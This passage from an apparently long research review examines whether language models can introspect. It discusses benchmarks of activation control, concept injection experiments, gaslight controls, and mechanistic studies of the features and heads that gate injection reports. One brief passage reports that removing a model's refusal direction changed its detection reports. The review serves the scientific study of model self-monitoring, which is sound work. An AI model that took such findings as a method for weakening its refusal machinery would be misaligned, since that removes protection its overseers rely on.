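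The ability does not come from training aimed at it. Kowalski and colleagues tested publicly released checkpoints from throughout the training of two Olmo models. The score was about 0.09 to 0.23 early in pretraining and 0.38 at the end. Training to follow instructions raised it only slightly, to 0.42 in the smaller model and 0.40 in the larger. The researchers attribute the rise to both better instruction-following and finer introspective abilities. But better instruction-following could explain the rise by itself, because a model can't obey "only at the end of the sentence" if it doesn't understand the phrase.

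Gemma 3 27B also factored polynomials as accurately when told to think about one of 30 concepts as it did without that instruction, from the easiest problems (96% correct) to the hardest (11%). Activation along the named concept's direction generally rose more than along the other 29, so the instruction wasn't just raising all of them. On the hardest problems, though, this difference was no longer clearly above zero.

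### Silent arithmetic

The concept in these experiments is always a word from the prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) also tested content that the model has to produce itself. They read Claude's activations with the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction that makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to produce that token now or later. Ranking the tokens by how strongly the current activations point along their directions gives a list of words the model is disposed to say.

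The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the list across a range of layers. They then told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same point, the lists contained "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, the lists switched to the next piece of "crookedly".

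Neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the instruction, so Claude can't have copied them from there by attention. It did the sum while writing about a painting. When it also had to think about a concept, the answer appeared near the top of the list in 72% of trials, down from 95% with the sum alone.

Doing a sum silently while copying a sentence is more impressive than keeping "bread" active, but the sum is about numbers. Claude doesn't need information about its own activations to do it, whether it works silently or writes out the steps.

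Another result comes closer to showing that the model represents its own thinking. When told *not* to think about something while copying a sentence, Claude usually failed, and words beginning with "fail" appeared among the top five in 93% of trials. "Damn" appeared in 82%. In the model before chat training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively read this as Claude judging its own thinking, but they point out that the instruction alone might produce these words, whether or not suppression fails. Comparing failed with successful attempts would help, but the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, so there are almost no successes to compare.

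### Is attention to the word enough?

Gurnee and colleagues included a condition that the benchmark lacks, in which the prompt mentions the concept or the sum but gives no instruction about it. On both tasks, mentioning the target put it at the top of the list in most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the target left it at about the same level as mentioning it, while telling the model that the concept was "irrelevant to this task" brought it well below that level.

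This seems to conflict with the benchmark, where "do not think about bread" returned most models to baseline. The difference may come from how the studies measure the concept. Gurnee and colleagues count a trial if the target comes top at any token in any layer, while Kowalski and colleagues average over the whole sentence. A concept that appears strongly at one comma and nowhere else would count fully by the first method and hardly at all by the second. The studies also used different models.

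Engage compares a prompt that contains the word "bread" with one that doesn't, so it combines the effect of the instruction with the effect of mentioning the word. The gap between "think" and "do not think" is better evidence of control, and so is Dial Rank, because in both the word is always in the prompt and only the instruction about it changes.

Even those results don't require the model to have access to its activations. The tokens of the copied sentence can attend to "bread" in the instruction and take in some of its content, and the words around "bread" can determine how much they take in. Lindsey suggests a similar mechanism, in which the model marks some tokens as more worth attending to than others. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* favours the same explanation, because an ability that is present in a model with 270 million parameters and shows no clear trend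 with model size is unlikely to be metacognition. The lack of a trend is weak evidence on its own, but it does suggest that the task is easy.

The benchmark doesn't show whether a model monitors its own activations, as a thermostat monitors room temperature, or only responds to the instruction, as an electric heater gives off more heat at a higher setting without measuring the temperature. A researcher could test this by adding some of the bread direction to the activations while the model copies at "intensity 2". If the model keeps track of its own state, it should then contribute less of that direction itself, whereas if it follows the instruction without checking, its contribution should stay the same. The test would still need a control, because later layers might damp any large disturbance.

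There are also limits to what an instruction can move. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the Jacobian lens. The researchers also took a probe for real Python code and removed the part that the lens can read. What remained stayed near its baseline, although real Python code moved the same kind of probe by several standard deviations. The instruction had activated the label without making Claude process the code as Python. A morality probe could also contain both a part that the lens can read and a part that it can't, so telling a model to "think about kindness" might shift only some of what the probe measures.

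### Comparison with score feedback

If models had a single ability to control their activations, those that do well when told what to think about should also do well when given only a score. Three models have been tested both ways.

| Model | Benchmark score | Rank among 25 | Result with a fixed sentence and score feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.538 | 1 | 10 of 30 tests significant (Aoki and colleagues) |
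| Gemma 4 31B | 0.249 | 21 | 0.4 points, only in the last turns (Baldelli and colleagues) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.136 | 23 | 1.1 points, sustained (Baldelli and colleagues) |

Llama scored highest on the benchmark, but Aoki and colleagues found no reliable control in that model. Qwen scored far lower on the benchmark but still moved its feedback score.

A low benchmark score evidently doesn't rule out a shift under feedback. Qwen isn't bad at moving its activations when told to, though. Its Engage effect is 3.27 standard deviations, while 1.1 points on the feedback scale is roughly 0.05 standard deviations. The two standard deviations are not equivalent, since the first comes from neutral sentences along a concept direction and the second from ordinary sentences on each readout. Qwen also grades the strength of a concept better than GLM 4.6V, which came second overall.

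Qwen's score is low mainly because of Temporal Control and Coverage. It would have scored 0.31 if it had matched Gemma 3 27B on just those two measures. The feedback experiment has no equivalent of either measure, since the model only has to shift an average over the sentence. The researchers also take both measures at a fixed point, 90% of the way through the layers. A model will do badly on both if its representation of the concept fades before that point, as it does by the final layer in some newer Claude models, even if the representation was strong in earlier layers. That might also partly explain why newer models score lower. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control may have moved into forms that their measures don't capture well.

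Baldelli and colleagues' feedback experiments also used different directions from the benchmark. The benchmark's concepts have everyday names, and an instruction can easily shift activations along their directions. Most of the readouts in the feedback experiments have no name, so the model has no word to attend to. Qwen's small shift on those unnamed readouts is harder to explain by attention to a word than Llama's large shift on bread, but it could still be a reaction to the scores rather than control of the activations.

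The mismatch rests on three shared models and two different feedback experiments, so it can't show that named concepts and scores require separate abilities. A better test would keep the model, sentence, layer and direction the same. In one group of sessions, the model would be told to think about bread. In the other, it would see only a score computed from the bread direction, with no mention of bread. If the model raised the projection in the first group but not in the second, its difficulty would be finding the direction rather than moving along it.

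## What a result must show to count as introspection

Definitions of introspection disagree about whether a model that labels a new sentence correctly has introspected or only read the sentence. They differ on how much better than an outsider the model must know its own state, and on what must happen inside the model when it reports correctly.

### Better than an outsider

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose an undemanding definition. They count a self-report as introspection if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting for how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the software picks that token with probability

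$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Comsa and Shanahan had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. Raising the temperature makes less likely tokens more probable. With two candidate tokens whose logits differ by 2, the likelier one has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. A high temperature therefore makes odd sentences more likely, and an odd sentence can lead the model to answer "high", so the temperature helps to cause the report.

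Song and colleagues object that anyone could give the same report after reading the sentence. In their analogy, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now say correctly that they have a fever, but they haven't introspected.

Song and colleagues also tested four OpenAI and Google models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and none did better than chance. This shows that the models had no usable access to their temperature. A model could in principle do better, because it computes the token probabilities itself and could detect how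 often the software picked an unlikely token.

Under their own definition, the model must do better than an outsider who uses no more computation than it does, because an outsider with unlimited computation could run a copy of the model and read its activations.

Limiting the outsider's computation doesn't solve the problem by itself. An outsider with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B and the target direction could find a projection at layer 16 by running half of the 32 layers and taking one dot product. The model has to run all 32 to give its answer, so its report would take more computation and be less accurate. Song and colleagues avoid this by excluding outsiders with "special knowledge of the situation", which presumably covers the weights and the direction. One could also count only the extra computation, since the model has already computed its activations by the time it answers.

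The outsider's strength also affects what a comparison can show. The input-only probe's result was informative because the probe matched the model even though it can't take negation or word order into account. If the probe had lost, those limits could have explained the loss, so the result would have been little evidence of introspection. Good evidence would require the model to beat an outsider that processes text as well as it does, such as another language model of similar size given the same prompt.

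Directions that a reader could name are easy to guess from the text, but directions without a clear meaning, which are harder to guess, may not be the kind of state that introspection is supposed to be about. Song and colleagues suggest that a shortcut to the value of one neuron wouldn't intuitively count as introspection, because the state is too "low level". A late principal component might be too low-level as well.

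### A reader of the text and a rival model

Aoki and colleagues restrict what the outsider knows rather than how much the outsider computes. In their strict version, the outsider sees only the model's input and output texts and must be unable to recover the quantity reliably from them. To *control* such a quantity, the model must use internal information that the prompt doesn't make explicit.

A result can meet one definition and fail the other. If a careful reader predicts 80% of the labels correctly and the model predicts 95%, Song and colleagues could count the model's advantage as introspection, but the result arguably fails the strict definition because the reader has also recovered the quantity. The labelled-example task with a morality probe fails the strict definition, which the fixed-sentence sessions were designed to meet.

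Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that a fine-tuned model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. If both had learned only from the examples, the first model should have had no advantage.

However, a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can by simulating itself, as Singh and colleagues point out. If asked whether its answer to some question would begin with a vowel, a model could work out the answer and check the first letter. The other model can't easily do the same, so the access is privileged, but the first model has only answered the question and examined the result.

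The advantage may also come from differences between the two models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) notes that models trained on different data, or with different built-in tendencies, could each predict themselves better without introspection. In the paper's tests on judgements about language, similarity between models largely explained the advantage.

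The same doubt applies to Llama and Gemma, which each predicted their own belief scores better than the other's. For projections, the comparison of writers and subjects found no such advantage in free writing. The equivalent test for reporting would have Qwen predict Llama's labels. It would also help to test a lightly retrained copy of Llama, because if the copy predicted Llama's labels almost as well as Llama did, similarity would be the more likely explanation.

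### Using a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues require a second-order representation as well as an advantage over outsiders. Producing a label computed from hidden states doesn't demonstrate such a representation, any more than classifying a film review does.

Their example of a report without such a representation is a simple threshold rule. Suppose a model's activation vectors usually have a length of about 100, and an experimenter raises it to 180. If some component makes the sentence "my activations were altered" likely whenever the length exceeds 150, the report will be accurate, and the activations will have caused it. Someone reading only the transcript couldn't detect the change as reliably. But the component just makes certain words more likely in response to a pattern, as many others do, and nothing in the model needs to represent the length as a fact about the model.

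Singh and colleagues use reflection in programming to show what more would be needed. An ordinary billing program multiplies a price by a tax rate. A reflective program can also check that it has a variable called "price", detect that the variable holds text instead of a number, and stop before the multiplication goes wrong. Both programs use the value, but only the reflective one can act on a description of it.

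They say they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they suggest some signs. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for something, such as hedging its answers. The state should also be distinct from the cue that triggers it. In the threshold example, it should respond to interference that leaves the vectors' length unchanged, but not to vectors that are long for an ordinary reason. The experiments with probe directions don't test for any of these signs. They measure the digit a model reports or the shift in its activations, and either could come from the same processing the model would use on any labelled text.

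Other accounts of self-knowledge require much less. Some philosophers, including Peter Carruthers, hold that people learn about their own states through the same kind of inference they use on others. Alex Byrne holds that you find out whether you believe it will rain by thinking about the weather rather than by looking inward. On Byrne's view, a model that predicts its morality score by considering whether the act was kind has followed the normal procedure for self-knowledge. The semantic-cue explanation would then describe how the model introspects, although its supporters offer it as a reason to think the model doesn't.

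That defence is limited, because Byrne's procedure depends on a close tie between the state and a question about the world. What you conclude about the weather is more or less what you believe about it. But a judgement about kindness matches a probe's output only most of the time, and component 128 may have no corresponding question about the world. Singh and colleagues grant that the inferential view is easier to satisfy, but say it isn't what motivates claims about introspective awareness in language models.

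Privileged access seems the more important condition in practice. Song and colleagues care about introspection because it could let people learn about a model without an external evaluator. A report inferred from the text adds nothing that an evaluator couldn't find. But a threshold rule that reliably reported interference would be useful even if it represented nothing. The second-order condition matters more for judging whether an ability will extend to untested states.

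### When the text cannot give the answer

In concept injection, the prompt is the same whether or not there is anything to report. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, and asked whether they noticed one. On some trials he added the direction for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream, and on the others he added nothing. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. They began to report an injected thought before the concept had appeared in their output.

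Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness, and concept injection does better on them than the reporting task.

| Criterion | Reporting a morality label | Concept injection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the description is correct | Well above chance | About 20% of injections, at best |
| Grounding: a different state would have led to a different description | Untested, since the text differs whenever the label does | Met, since only the activations differ |
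| Internality: the model doesn't infer the state from its own output | Doubtful, since the scenario is in the model's own reply and suggests the label | Met |
| Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state before describing it | Untested | Indirect evidence only |

The last criterion is close to what Singh and colleagues require. If an injection makes the word "love" likely, a model may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having noticed anything. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected an *unexpected* thought. He argues that a model that answers "yes" must first have registered something about its state, because an impulse to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". He calls this evidence indirect.

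The criteria apply to descriptions, so control tasks don't fit them well. The people in Shibata and colleagues' experiment changed a brain signal they couldn't describe, which doesn't demonstrate introspective awareness by these criteria. The same would be true of a model that shifted its projection but couldn't say anything about it.

Singh and colleagues doubt that a model's "yes" tracks the injection, even when it is correct. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual here" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but its activations are unchanged. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the ordinary trials but also reported injections on the gaslight trials.

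A model might reasonably make that mistake when it has just read that it is obsessed with apples and must choose between an injected thought and nothing. Llama and Qwen also failed when Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, which is more telling. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also reproduced much of Lindsey's result but failed with three options.

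Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, reply that a manipulative prompt changes the hidden states, as an intervention does, so a model that confuses the two may know its state but be wrong about the source. Similarly, someone can know that they feel hot without knowing whether the cause is a fever or the room. Singh and colleagues accept that identifying the source is a separate ability from second-order representation. Their result therefore counts against the claim that models detect interventions, but leaves open whether models detect something about their own state.

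In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models often notice an injection without being able to tell which concept it was, and tend to guess common words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the activations of their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, did carry information about the concept. They had the model choose by number from a reshuffled list of nine concepts, so that a tendency to say "music" wouldn't produce the right number. Under the best prompt, a late layer carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept it was. Results varied by concept, with "programming" identified almost every time and "bread" never.

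Researchers also disagree about whether any large disturbance would lead a model to report an injection. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten words and asked the model which word, if any, had been affected. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters were right in 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. With random directions of the same length, tested with one set of labels, they were right in 0% to 7% of trials and reported an injection no more often than when there was none. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector.

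But the comparison was uneven, because they had selected from a large vocabulary the 300 concepts that each model located best, and had not selected among the random directions in the same way. A comparison with unselected concepts would be fairer.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, also have contrary evidence that some models, under some conditions, do respond to meaningless disturbances. They disturbed one of nine sentences, using concepts in half the trials and random directions in the other half, and the base version of OLMo 3 32B named the right sentence 89.6% of the time. Even if it was right in every concept trial, it must have been right in at least 79% of the random-direction trials. Their disturbance covered a whole sentence instead of one word, which may be why it was easier to locate.

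Rubin and colleagues also found that the task may require less than it seems to. Early in training, when the model's own answers were still at chance, a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could identify the disturbed sentence with 98.3% accuracy. In the untrained network, the probe already reached 37%, where chance is 11%. The architecture alone carries some information about the disturbance forward, so a model that learns to report the disturbance has learned to use information that is easy to find, and may have no access to anything subtler.

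### What happens inside the model

Correct answers alone don't show whether a report comes from a threshold rule or from something more like reflection, so several groups have looked for the mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B with transcoders, separately trained approximations that split a layer's computation into many small features. They found "gate" features in the later layers that promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it. These features, which they call evidence carriers, suppress the gates.

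To test this, they reset the strongest gates to their values from a run without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the gates their values from an injected run during a run without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Naming the concept depended largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming can occur separately.

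The ability to detect injections appears during the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Training also made the models less likely to report what they detected. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection of moderate-strength injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

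Zou and colleagues looked instead at attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own weighted sum over earlier tokens. They found 32 gate heads in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports an injection, and one or two router heads in a later layer that help determine where the model says the injection occurred. They combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' injection in about 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their normal values, the models mostly reported nothing, even though the router heads supplied a location.

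Zou and colleagues argue that this goes beyond a direct translation of the disturbance into an answer, and so supports a metacognitive interpretation in a functional sense. It does show that several steps lie between the disturbance and the answer. But a model that has to say which of ten lines contains a spelling mistake, or "none", must also decide whether there is a mistake and where it is. If the same gate heads held back the answer in that task, they would be general machinery for saying "none". Macar and colleagues' gates may also be general machinery, since many of them respond to ordinary text that precedes a negative answer. Both groups' findings look to me more like an elaborate version of the threshold rule, with many detectors in place of one, than like reflection.

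Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show that a model's answer can fail to reflect what its activations contain. They injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking whether there had been an injection, so the model had to rely on traces in what it had stored. Qwen's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. After the model read a document on how such introspection might work, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. When the researchers translated the activations at each layer into words, the probability of "yes" under injection approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

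The document doesn't help every model. It lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, mostly because the model began to report injections that hadn't happened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the injected representation persists and that later processing can read it. They say nothing in their results requires second-order monitoring.

### The same tests for probe directions

Nobody has yet traced how a model produces a label in Ji-An and colleagues' task. A study could start by changing the projection without changing the sentence. In the invented example from earlier, a sentence had average activations (2, 1, 1), the target direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the projection of 2.0 was above the median of 1.5. Subtracting the target direction from every token's activations gives an average of (1.4, 0.2, 1) and a projection of 1.0, so the correct label changes from 1 to 0.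 Subtracting (0.8, −0.6, 0) changes the activations by the same amount but leaves the projection at 2.0. If the model bases its label on the projection, the label should change after the first subtraction but not after the second.

A model's report should also be accurate when nobody has altered its activations. Tang and colleagues point out that a model that reports substituted values well but natural ones badly is detecting an anomaly instead of reading the signal. In the models they trained to report both, the attention heads that carried natural values only partly overlapped with those that carried substituted values. Findings from concept injection may therefore apply only partly when a model reports a projection that nobody has altered.

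With a morality probe, passing both tests would not be enough, because pushing the activations towards cruelty may make the model process the sentence as if it were crueler. The researcher could apply the same disturbance and ask the model whether the act was acceptable. If the label and the moral verdict change together, the model may only be judging the scenario. If the label follows the projection while the verdict stays the same, the model's reading of the text no longer explains the label. That result is possible only if part of the probe direction doesn't influence the verdict. Such a part probably exists, since an accurate probe can rely on information that the model doesn't use. But if the model doesn't use the information, its failure to report it would be hard to interpret.

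Researchers could next find the heads that carry information from the new sentence to the position where the model gives the digit. They could run the task once with labels from the probe and once with labels from human annotators, resetting the same heads both times. If the two tasks depend on the same heads to the same extent, ordinary in-context learning is a sufficient explanation. A component that mattered for the probe's labels, but not for the human labels or the moral verdict, would be a candidate for the separate process that Singh and colleagues ask for.

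Researchers disagree, however, about what shared machinery would mean. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) proposes that a self-report is faithful if it shares computation with the decision it describes. Singh and colleagues look for a process that can be separated from the first-order one. A report could meet both criteria if it drew on the computation that produced the state and then went through further steps of its own. A study that found only the shared computation would support the claim that the report is faithful, but would not show that it is second-order.

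The baselines matter as much as the circuit. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) scores reports against a sham intervention, a random disturbance with the same impact, an observer who sees only the text, and a linear probe on the same activations. It also includes a model trained to succeed, so that a failure can't be blamed on an impossible test. If the labels came from a late principal component, the linear probe would show whether the activations contained the information to report, and the observer's score would show how much of it the text reveals.

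In sessions with repeated scores, researchers could block attention from the score tokens to the sentence before them while leaving the scores visible. If the projection still shifted as before, the model would be responding to the numbers without linking them to the states that were scored.
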